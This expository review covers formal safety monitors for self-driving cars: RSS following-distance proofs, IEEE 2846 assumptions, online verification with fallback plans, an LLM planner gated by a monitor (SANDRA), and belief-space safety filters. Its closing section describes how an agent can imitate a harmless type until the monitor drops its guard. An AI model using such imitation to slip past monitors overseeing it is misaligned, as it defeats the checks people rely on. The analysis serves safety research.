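If the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it travels at least 20²/12, or 33.3 m, before it stops, so the rear car needs a gap of about 32 m. With a limit of 8 m/s², the car ahead may stop in 25 m and the gap grows to about 40 m. With no limit, the car ahead might stop instantly, so the rear car needs the full 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car that assumes no limit has to treat every vehicle in front as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow.

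Now suppose the designer chose the limit of 6 m/s² and the driver ahead brakes at 8. The gap is about 8 m too short. If the rear car does only the minimum, it hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h, but it could avoid the crash by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4. The formula is based on a rear car that accelerates until the last moment and then brakes no harder than it must, so there is often some slack when the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed.

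Response time also has a large effect. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, uses the same example values except for a response time of 0.3 s, which cuts the gap from 40 m to 34 m. A slower response lengthens the gap, which matters if a car sends some of its computing to a remote server. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, use RSS to decide when a car may do this.

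Suppose the response takes 0.5 s with on-board planning and 0.8 s with remote planning, and switching back takes 0.05 s. With the limit at 8 m/s², the car needs about 50 m to rely on the server. Between 42 and 50 m, it still uses the server but gets its own planner ready. Below 42 m, it switches back and brakes. In simulation, Dehler and colleagues found this safer than earlier ways of sharing the computing, but they expect it to reduce how long a car can use the server.

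### From a safe distance to a proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars travelling side by side are always too close lengthwise, but they aren't in danger while each keeps to its lane. Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which depends on how the danger arose. A car that drifted towards the other must stop drifting, and one that came too close behind another must brake.

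After its response time, the rear car must brake at *a*min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than *a*max,brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the one ahead:

1. The rear car starts from rest, and it may not set off until the gap is safe.
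2. While the gap is safe, there can be no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car responds properly. The formula allows enough room for it to stop in time, however the front car brakes within the limit.
4. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until it does. In both cases the argument returns to step 2.

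The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than the limit and never rolls backwards. It holds for a journey of any length and does not depend on how well the rest of the car's software drives.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with KeYmaera X, a computer program for proving properties of moving systems. Their proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout the drive:

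$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}\ \le\ x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

Here *x_r* and *x_f* are the positions of the two cars. The condition means that the place where the rear car could stop is never beyond the place where the front car could stop. Strauss and Mitsch also generated monitors that compare a car's real motion with the motion in the proof. These monitors can detect when the proof no longer applies, for instance because the car ahead is braking too hard.

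A car makes the RSS calculation separately for each neighbour and then obeys the strictest result. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, whereas the work of building a joint shield grows exponentially. The car can treat each neighbour separately because its duties never conflict. RSS does not require a front car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car between a braking car and a fast one would have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

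RSS also relies on cooperation in places. When two cars meet head-on in the same lane, the safe distance is enough only if both brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the car on the wrong side should have to brake harder. Their proof that accidents would disappear if every road user followed the rules also covers junctions and blocked views.

### Slopes, ice and uncertain measurements

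The parameters in the formula depend on the road as well as on the cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, examines what happens when they vary. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, and it is less effective downhill because gravity pulls the car forwards. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

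For example, a car that can brake at 4 m/s² on a level wet road can brake at only about 3 m/s² on a 10 percent downhill slope. In the earlier example with a limit of 8 m/s², this raises the required gap from 40 to 59 m. Losing 1 m/s² of its own braking therefore adds more than twice as much to the gap as allowing for an extra 2 m/s² of braking by the car ahead.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for a wide range of conditions. In this selection, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The top row gives the rear car's braking.

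| Braking of the car ahead | 0.6–1.0 *g* | 0.3–0.4 *g* | 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 8.8 m | 68.2 m | 663.5 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695.3 m |
| Over 1 *g* | 72.4 m | 131.9 m | 727.2 m |

A car that always kept the gap needed in the worst case would stay more than 700 m behind the one ahead, even on a dry summer day. But a gap that suits dry roads is too short on ice, and the two cars may not have the same grip. The front car may brake on a cleared strip of road while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

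Measurements can also be wrong. In the example at 20 m/s with a limit of 8 m/s², a car that overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s leaves a gap about 2.4 m too short. Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad readings always has some probability, however small, so no proof about a real car can be complete.

They also found a case that the formula misses, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose a car can brake at 4 m/s² and is designed on the assumption that the car ahead will brake at no more than 2 m/s². If both are travelling at 50 km/h, the formula requires no gap, because the car ahead would need a longer distance to stop. But the rear car may still be accelerating as the car ahead begins to slow. It gains 1.5 m before its stronger brakes bring the two speeds level, so they would collide if the gap were any smaller. Koopman and colleagues add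 a term for this case. The original proof still holds, because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the limit for the car ahead, but a designer whose car is guaranteed to brake harder than that limit needs the added term.

To avoid using one worst case everywhere, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small sets, such as dry level motorway or icy hill. Each set has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. For example, it might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather because bridges ice over first. The remaining risk is that the car chooses the wrong set. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing for later work, so the proposal doesn't show how small that risk can be.

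### Who chooses the numbers

A driver cannot know how good the brakes of the car ahead are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the limits, with different values for human and robotic drivers and for dry and icy roads. Weast (2020), who works at Intel, adds in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that the values should follow local norms, because ideas of a safe distance differ between countries such as Germany and Italy. Weast also argues that a car required never to hit the one ahead would have to assume that every vehicle had the brakes of a racing car.

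The technical standards body IEEE took on part of this task. Its *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) explains that governments and industry needed an open, technology-neutral standard that sets limits on what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022), lists the minimum set of assumptions that developers of automated driving systems must consider. It covers common driving situations and identifies the movements that could bring another road user closer. The developer then assumes a limit for each movement. When the car follows another vehicle, the limit is on how hard that vehicle may brake. When another driver is behind the car, the developer must also consider how fast that driver may accelerate and how weakly they may brake.

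The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) gives the definition as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard does not specify how rare a behaviour must be before a developer may ignore it, and it leaves the values to the developer, so one manufacturer could choose 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s². IEEE's working group also describes the assumptions as a minimum for a set of scenarios, so a developer may need further assumptions for other situations.

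Two later documents extend the standard. The amendment 2846a-2025, published in May 2026, covers additional scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). The recommended practice 3321-2024 gives developers methods for choosing values for a particular setting, updating them as a situation develops and checking how they affect the safety model's output, but it doesn't supply the values.

To find limits on reasonably foreseeable behaviour, Certad and colleagues analysed nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the situations the standard describes and recorded the most extreme movement of each kind. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle ahead braked at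 2.0 m/s² at most.

That is far too low a limit for an emergency. It would allow the rear car in the earlier example to follow at 1.5 m, although it would need about 23 m if the driver ahead braked at 8 m/s². Probably nobody had to brake hard during those three hours. The method can also set a limit too high. The highest acceleration recorded for a pedestrian crossing the road was 6.45 m/s², about twice the 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote for the sprinter Usain Bolt. It may well be a tracking error. Discarding the most extreme readings would reduce such errors, but only longer and more varied recordings can show how people brake in emergencies.

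### Causing an accident and suffering one

RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if they failed to make their proper response. A car that always responds properly may suffer accidents that others cause, but it should never cause one. The monitor of one car can guarantee this because it depends on that car's own conduct. But passengers and pedestrians want to avoid injury whoever is to blame, and the guarantee doesn't cover injuries in accidents that others cause.

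For example, a pedestrian may be waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS lets the car assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible for it. Suppose a car follows another at a proper distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may have no time to stop and no free lane to move into. To guard against this at 30 m/s, it would have to stay about 45 m back even with strong brakes, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers commonly keep much less. RSS therefore lets the car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.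 If that assumption is wrong and the following car hits the stationary vehicle, the fault lies with the driver who swerved, even though that driver was not in the collision.

Unnecessary braking is a more practical problem. Weast argues that a sensor that detects a nonexistent obstacle makes the ride uncomfortable but does not cause a crash, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But Weast also writes that human drivers often follow too closely. A car that braked hard for imaginary obstacles could therefore be hit from behind repeatedly. Under RSS, the car would not be at fault for these accidents if it braked within the limit, so a monitor that checked only the RSS rules would allow such braking.

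Defenders of RSS can reply that it already requires more than the law does. Weast gives the example of a car that has a green light while another runs the red. Traffic law would blame the driver who ran the red, but under rule 3 the first car must yield if it can.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They argue that RSS assigns responsibility without explicitly considering what caused the accident, and propose measuring how much one agent's action reduces the other's options for avoiding a collision, compared with the action people would normally expect. Suppose a pedestrian could safely make 80 percent of their possible movements if a robot went straight on, as expected, but only 20 percent if it cut across their path. The robot's score for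 cutting across would be (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75. A courteous action that adds options gets a negative score.

This measure distinguishes degrees of responsibility, but it still needs a norm. An agent that does exactly what people expect always scores zero, however few options it leaves to others. George and colleagues suggest RSS as one possible source of the expected action for vehicles, but the measure would then also have the limits of RSS.

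### When another driver breaks the assumptions

The proof no longer applies once another driver goes beyond the limits, but rule 5 still requires the car to try to avoid the accident. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define this duty, the car first predicts that the other driver will keep doing what they are doing, so a braking car will brake until it stops. It then looks for a manoeuvre, such as braking harder or changing lanes, that ends in a safe situation and, if the prediction is right, avoids a collision. The manoeuvre must respect the car's duties to everybody else on the road and stay within set limits on braking and steering. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out.

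In the example where the gap was 8 m too short, the car could meet this duty by braking at 4.7 m/s² if the road had enough grip, or by changing lanes if the next lane had room. The boxed-in car may have no permitted manoeuvre, in which case rule 5 requires nothing more of it. The prediction can also be wrong, because a driver who is braking may swerve as well. Rule 5 therefore makes accidents less likely but does not strengthen the guarantee.

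The words "without causing another" also refer to blame. Suppose a lorry is only 5 m behind the car when the driver ahead brakes hard. The car may brake up to the limit, even if the lorry then hits it, because keeping a safe distance was the lorry driver's duty. RSS does not compare the two collisions, as a designer who wanted to minimise injuries would, so that duties to different neighbours cannot conflict.

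Rule 5 can often work because under RSS a situation counts as dangerous well before a crash becomes inevitable. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test situations, treats this caution as desirable for cars on the road but unhelpful for tests. It replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on the limits of physics, and looks for situations where a crash is physically avoidable but the software under test fails to avoid it.

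### Crashes against traffic flow

A higher limit means fewer crashes but also fewer cars on the road. The table extends the example to a lane full of cars 5 m long, all travelling at 20 m/s and keeping exactly the RSS gap. The last column gives the speed at which a car hits the one ahead if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum RSS requires.

| Assumed limit | Gap | Cars per hour | Impact speed |
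|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 | 37 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 | 23 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 | No impact |
| None | 65 m | 1,020 | No impact |

Removing the limit nearly halves the traffic compared with a limit of 6 m/s². Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces traffic by only about 10 percent and covers almost all the braking an ordinary car can do, since Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 *g*. These figures are for perfectly uniform traffic. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) analyses the same quantity more generally, as the traffic a road can carry when every car keeps enough distance to avoid blame for a crash.

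Simulations of mixed traffic support the claim that assuming the worst case reduces performance. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) reports that an earlier controller, which assumed worst-case braking by the vehicle ahead, significantly reduced road capacity until most cars were connected and automated. The new controller instead limited the probability of coming too close to that vehicle. With enough automated cars, capacity was then higher than with human drivers alone.

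Certad and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Rodionova and others that varied the RSS parameters in CARLA, a driving simulator. Assertive settings gave the most useful driving while meeting the safety limits. This suggests that the most cautious values are not always worth the loss of useful driving, although a simulator cannot show how often real drivers would exceed the limits.

*Vision Zero* (2019), by the creators of RSS, argues more optimistically that driver-assistance systems could prevent almost all car accidents without reducing the amount of traffic a road can carry. Today's automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close. The proposed system would act earlier to prevent the emergency, without lowering speeds everywhere.

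More recent work does not settle the effect on traffic. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance to space out air taxis and notes that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow. *Slower but Faster* (2026), a simulation of city junctions that does not use RSS, measures both collisions and delay, and describes its 2-second interval as a compromise between them. At three times the normal traffic, one of its control methods caused 2.7 collisions per run and the others almost none. Because its simulated drivers all behave identically, these counts can rank the methods but cannot predict how many crashes would happen on a real road.

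## Checking each plan and keeping a safe fallback

RSS gives a car separate rules for different kinds of encounter. Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a more general method, online verification. While the car drives, a monitor computes every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It accepts a new plan only if the plan ends in a fallback that stays clear of all those places.

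The monitor works during the drive because nobody could check every situation beforehand. Pek, Koschi and Althoff count about 10⁸² distinct situations with ten other road users and five lanes, even if each quantity, such as a speed or a lane width, can take only 20 values (*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*).

The aim is legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines this as never causing an accident, even though other road users may do anything the traffic rules allow. This assumes that physics and traffic law limit what other road users do.

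### Where the others could be

In set-based prediction, the monitor starts from each road user's measured position and speed, allowing for measurement error. It then considers every acceleration up to a limit and computes the region the road user could occupy at each moment. The computed region may be larger than the true one but never smaller.

If another car can accelerate or brake at up to *a*, its position after *t* seconds may be up to ½*at*² ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. With *a* at 4 m/s², that is 8 m after 2 s and 32 m after 4 s, so looking twice as far ahead makes the uncertainty four times as large.

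Assuming that vehicles follow traffic rules further reduces the area they could reach. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that vehicles do not reverse along their lane, accelerate beyond a set top speed or enter a lane that runs the other way. The table shows how far a car travelling at 10 m/s could get if its top speed is 14 m/s.

| Time ahead | Limited acceleration only | With no reversing and a top speed |
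|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 12 to 28 m | 12 to 26 m |
| 4 s | 8 to 72 m | 12.5 to 54 m |

### Attaching a fallback to a plan

A car's planner usually optimizes for a comfortable ride and plans around the most likely behavior of other road users. Its plan covers several seconds, and the later part often crosses a region that another road user could occupy. If the monitor rejected every such plan, the car would hardly move, so the monitor approves only the first part and attaches a fallback to it. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff start the fallback at the last point on the plan from which the monitor can still guarantee a way out, so that the monitor intervenes as late as possible.

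The fallback may brake or swerve. The test car could brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 s. At 12.5 m/s, it needs about 23 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 m sideways into the next lane takes about 1.2 s, during which it travels 15 m. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore continue 8 m further before it has to begin the fallback. At 5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving, since the car can stop in less than 5 m but needs about 6 m to swerve.

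The fallback must also end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as being stopped in a suitable place or following another vehicle at a safe distance. Computing all such states would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use only those from which the car has enough room to brake or swerve. Unlike a worst-case safe set, these states are safe only if other road users obey traffic law.

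### Why the car stays safe at every step

The proof is by induction:

1. The car starts at a standstill. If the monitor cannot approve the first plan, the car stays where it is.
2. Suppose that at some later step the car is following an approved plan with a fallback attached.
3. If the monitor approves the next plan, the car switches to it. That plan has its own fallback.
4. If the monitor rejects the next plan, the car continues with the old one, including its fallback.

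In both cases the car is still following an approved plan, so the argument applies again at the next step.

The old fallback remains valid because it already allowed for everything the others could legally do. For example, it allowed for another car being anywhere from 12.5 to 54 m ahead, and that car turns out to be within that range. A failed check means only that the monitor has found no safe way to continue with the new plan, not that a crash is coming. If the danger passes, the monitor can approve another plan before the monitored car has finished its fallback.

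Like the RSS proof, this one holds however badly the planner works. Pek and Althoff tested this with a BMW on a closed site, using a planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car stayed safe in all 127 of their experiments, some of which used ordinary plans, but the obstacles on the track were foam dummies and the moving vehicles existed only in the car's software. The proof assumes that the sensors detect everyone in view and that the car follows its path accurately, although a designer can allow for steering errors by treating obstacles as larger than they are.

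### The price of looking further ahead

The monitor has to predict how others will move until the fallback is complete. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) simulate a car that travels at 9 m/s and whose fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², which stops it in 2.25 s. Braking at 2 m/s² would take 4.5 s. If another car could speed up or slow down by up to 4 m/s², the uncertainty in its position by the end of the stop would grow from about 10 m to 40 m. A larger region of possible positions overlaps more of the monitored car's possible paths, so a gentler fallback makes the monitor more conservative. Harder braking makes it more permissive, but the stop is less comfortable whenever the monitor triggers it.

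Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, asked 31 people to compare an adaptive cruise control with and without the monitor in a driving simulator. Participants felt significantly safer with the monitor in four of five dangerous motorway scenarios and more comfortable in three. But the monitored version also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary one ignored, so some of the benefit may have come from that information rather than from the fallbacks.

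Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, objects that avoiding every place another car could reach blocks ordinary overtaking. A slow car in the next lane might stay there or change lanes, so within a few seconds its predicted region covers both lanes. The faster car must then stay behind, although the slow car cannot fully block both lanes at once. Approving only the first part of a plan reduces this problem, because the faster car can begin to overtake while it is still able to drop back. But its fallback is a single path that must avoid the slow car whether it stays in its lane or changes lanes.

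Da would instead prepare a separate path for each possible future. Each path only has to be safe in its own future, but two paths must be identical until the car can tell which future is happening. If the slow car might begin to change lanes in 2 s and the sensors take 0.3 s to detect it, the overtaking car's two paths must stay identical until at least 2.3 s. Da proves that this is safe as long as the car keeps observing. If its sensors fail after planning, it can no longer choose between the paths. A single approved fallback doesn't need new observations, which is a strong reason to accept some of the extra caution.

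### Road users the car cannot see

A region may look empty only because the car cannot see into it. Orzechowski and colleagues identify the edges of the car's field of view where someone with the right of way could emerge. At each edge, the monitor adds an imaginary vehicle that may be anywhere along the edge and travel at any speed up to 110 percent of the speed limit. It then predicts this vehicle's movements the same way it predicts a visible vehicle's.

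In one simulation, a container hides the main road at a T-junction until the car is about 2 m from joining it. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car approaches at full speed and brakes too late to prevent a collision unless the other driver reacts. With it, the car slows early and stops when a real vehicle appears. If the road were clear, the car would slow to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue.

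The method can be more cautious than necessary because it has no memory. In another simulation, a passing vehicle briefly blocks the view of a lane that the car had already partly seen. The monitor again assumes that a vehicle could be anywhere behind the obstruction, so the car slows more than it needs to.

### Tests with recorded city traffic

In a 2020 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. They report that the automated car carried out only safe plans, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Pek's dissertation describes three such situations from the Munich area.

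In the first scenario, the car plans to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. For about three seconds, the monitor cannot rule out a collision, so the fallback stops the car at the junction. Once a cyclist has passed, the monitor approves the turn. In the second scenario, the car changes lanes in dense traffic. Its fallback at first is to return to its old lane, but the car never has to use any fallback. In the third scenario, a pedestrian looking at a phone walks into the road, and the fallback slows the car until the car's planner reacts.

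Pek repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scenario with the planner that ignored everyone else. At the junction, the monitor had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but the car waited for less than two seconds and then turned safely. With the pedestrian, the monitor intervened repeatedly, but the car still averaged 6.4 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.1 m/s it averaged with the ordinary planner.

These tests support the claim that safety does not depend on the planner. They are weaker evidence about the effect on traffic, because recorded drivers cannot react to a car that brakes suddenly. TUM (2020) quotes Althoff as saying the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

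To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Pek recorded four trips by a human driver along a 17 km route near Munich. The monitor then went through the recordings, checking several times per second of driving whether a fallback would exist if the driver kept the same controls. On the trip with the most interventions, it found a new fallback in 6,056 of 6,157 checks. In the other 101 (1.6 percent), each of which Pek examined by hand, an automated car would have had to use its previous fallback.

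| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unnecessary |
| Fallback software failed to find a solution | 14 | Unnecessary |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road | 7 | Unnecessary |

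More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. The longest of these would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 s, which could be dangerous with another vehicle close behind. Adding right-of-way rules could remove up to a third of all interventions, but the car would then rely on other drivers to give way.

Pek also reports that the monitor never missed a dangerous situation. This is partly true by definition, because Pek counted a situation as safe if it met the same legal specification that the monitor uses. The trips do not show how often other people break that specification.

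### Letting an LLM choose the manoeuvre

If safety does not depend on the planner, an LLM can do the planning. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, built such a system:

1. Software describes the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in words.
2. The LLM ranks three manoeuvres, each of which combines a change of speed with a choice of lane.
3. The monitor translates a manoeuvre into a logical formula. "Stop", for example, means that the car's speed eventually falls to about zero and stays there.
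4. The monitor computes everywhere the car could go while performing the manoeuvre and avoiding the others' predicted regions. If no possible position remains at some moment, it rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next.
5. If all three fail, or the LLM does not answer in time, the car carries out its fallback.

In one example, a car approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The monitor rejects this because after 2.4 s every position the car could reach overlaps with the vehicle ahead. It also rejects the second choice, changing lanes at the current speed. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, avoids a collision but fails when the monitor also checks traffic rules. The car is going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so the fallback brings it to a stop.

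Lin and colleagues used a motorway simulator to compare versions of SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier LLM driver that reviews its own decisions. The table shows the results of 30 runs per method with four lanes and dense traffic. Distances include only the runs without a collision.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 95 m | None available |
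| SANDRA, most likely movements | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 97% | 68 m | 25% |
| SANDRA, all predicted movements | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, all predicted movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

Allowing for every movement in the set-based prediction prevented all collisions, here and in two other traffic settings, and only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled. One reason the reduction was small is that this version covered only the next 1.6 s, compared with 3 s for the version that used the most likely movements. Adding traffic rules reduced the distance more, mainly because the car began most runs too close to the one ahead and had to brake first.

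The runs used only ten starting situations per setting. The simulated drivers followed a standard model of how people keep their distance, so the runs did not test the monitor against reckless driving. The check in step 4 also slightly overestimates where the car can go, so it could in principle pass a manoeuvre that the car cannot perform. The lasting guarantee comes from the fallback, which the system computes separately.

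The LLM was also slow. In a separate test, GPT-4o took 5.6 s on average to answer, while the safety check took about 0.03 s. A car at 14 m/s travels nearly 80 m in 5.6 s. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres without the LLM was faster than waiting for its answer. The safety comes from the monitor, but the LLM may still be useful for choosing among safe manoeuvres, for instance to follow a passenger's instructions.

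### Where the fallback can fail

The proof does not cover a road user who breaks a rule on which the monitor relies. Pek, Koschi and Althoff reduce this problem by having the monitor stop assuming that a person will follow a rule as soon as that person breaks it. In their example, a pedestrian crosses on red about 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the fallback avoids a collision. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop from that speed. If the pedestrian had stepped out 10 m ahead, the car could not have braked in time, even if the monitor had dropped its assumption immediately.

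In the Munich recording, while the pedestrian with the phone was still on the pavement, Pek dropped the rule against crossing. The fallback worked because somebody had anticipated that the pedestrian would break the rule. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to drop it, but safety would then depend on that program. Dropping the rule for every pedestrian would remove the need for such a program, but would slow the car beside any busy pavement.

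Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other drivers may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own method, legal safety, has a similar weakness, since other drivers may not follow the law. For example, both methods would allow the car to brake suddenly in its own lane in front of a lorry that is following too closely.

Stopping can also be dangerous if the car stops in the wrong place. Pek's monitor does not let a fallback end inside a junction, so the car must be able to stop before the junction or clear it completely. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop in a city street, but not while the car is crossing or joining another lane. For motorways, Lin and colleagues suggest that the fallback could end by switching to a cruise control that has been proved correct. This keeps the car moving, but the cruise control needs working sensors for as long as it runs, which a stored plan to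 stop does not.

Some systems keep a last resort that has not passed any check. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give a robot several alternatives in order of preference, such as a simpler planner or repeating the last command. The monitor checks each of these, but not the final option, which is usually to stop. They demonstrate this in Pac-Man, where the last resort is to stay in place. That is harmless while the ghosts are far away, but a ghost can catch a player who stands still. An unchecked last resort is useful when every check fails, but it does not replace the approved fallback that the induction requires.

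Other tasks have no safe place to stop halfway. Suppose the LLM assistant is about to pay for a flight before it has booked a hotel. By the logic of online verification, the monitor should approve the payment only if the traveller will still have an acceptable fallback whatever the travel company's agent does next within its contract. A fully refundable fare or a hotel room already on hold would provide one. If the traveller has neither, the monitor has to block the payment or approve it without a fallback.

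## Updating beliefs about the other agents during an encounter

The monitors described so far mostly keep the same assumption about another agent throughout an encounter, or drop it when an agent breaks a rule. A belief-space safety filter instead keeps a probability for each kind of agent it might be facing and updates these probabilities during the encounter, based on the agent's movements. It guards only against actions that the kinds still considered likely could take.

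*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this filter because existing safety methods ignored what a robot could still learn. A car approaching someone at the roadside will often learn within a second or two whether that person means to cross. But a worst-case monitor plans as if the car will stay equally uncertain for the whole encounter, so it is more cautious than necessary.

### From beliefs to actions

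Hu and colleagues call the kind of agent its type, written *θ*. A type may be a class of road user, such as a pedestrian, or a hidden state, such as an intended destination. For each type, the designer specifies the set of actions *U_θ* open to such an agent. The monitor's belief *b(θ)* is the probability it gives to that type. At each step, it guards against the inferred action set:

$$\widehat U(z)=\bigcup_{\theta:\,b(\theta)\ge\tau}U_\theta(x)$$

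Here *x* is the physical situation, *z* is that situation together with the belief, and *τ* is a threshold that the designer chooses. The set contains every action open to at least one type whose probability is *τ* or more. If *τ* is zero, the filter guards against every type. A higher threshold makes the filter more permissive.

The value function has the same form as in the worst-case game:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o\in\widehat U(z)}V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}$$

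The margin *g* still depends only on the physical situation, but *F* now gives the next belief as well as the next positions and speeds, so the calculation accounts for what the monitor will learn from each move. The governed agent's best action may therefore be one that makes the other agent reveal its type. The calculation also accounts for dropped types, which return as soon as their probability climbs back to the threshold.

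Hu and colleagues prove that the governed agent can stay safe from any *z* where *V* is zero or more, as long as the other agent takes only actions in the inferred set. This condition, which they call the inference hypothesis, requires the monitor to give a type a probability of at least *τ* before the other agent takes an action that only that type could take.

### A pedestrian or a Segway rider

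In the main example, a car approaches a person who is crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up. Along one axis, a pedestrian can move at −2 to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at −8 to 0 m/s. While both types remain possible, the car has to allow for any speed from −8 to 2 m/s, so after one second the person could be anywhere in a 10 m stretch. If the monitor rules out a Segway rider, the stretch shrinks to 4 m.

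Suppose the monitor starts with even odds between a pedestrian and a rider, and a threshold of 0.2. If the car observes a movement that is five times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider, the odds become 5 to 1. The probability of a rider falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, which is below the threshold, so the monitor drops that type. If the movement is only three times as likely for a pedestrian, the probability of a rider falls to 0.25, and the monitor keeps guarding against speeds down to −8 m/s.

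The likelihoods for each type come from a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and −4 m/s for the rider. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s (an illustrative value), standing still is about five times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider, and moving at −0.6 m/s is about three times as likely. A speed of −2 m/s is equally likely for both, so observing it doesn't change the monitor's belief about which type it is facing.

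### Why an agent might hide its type

A person who keeps moving at −2 m/s can prevent the monitor from determining their type indefinitely. The uncertainty slows the car down, but the filter still guards against both types. The value function also accounts for this behaviour, because the opponent in the game may choose any move in the inferred set, including an uninformative one.

Imitating a harmless type is more dangerous. A Segway rider can stand still until the monitor drops the rider type, then set off at −8 m/s. In the simplified example, no speed from −2 to 2 m/s would restore the rider type's probability, because each fits a pedestrian at least as well. The monitor's first warning is therefore a move it had ruled out, which the proof does not cover.

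The monitor also takes longer to correct its belief after a longer imitation. After ten observations of the rider standing still, it needs four observations at −8 m/s to bring the rider's probability back above 0.2. If the monitor makes ten observations a second, the rider covers about 3 m during those four observations.

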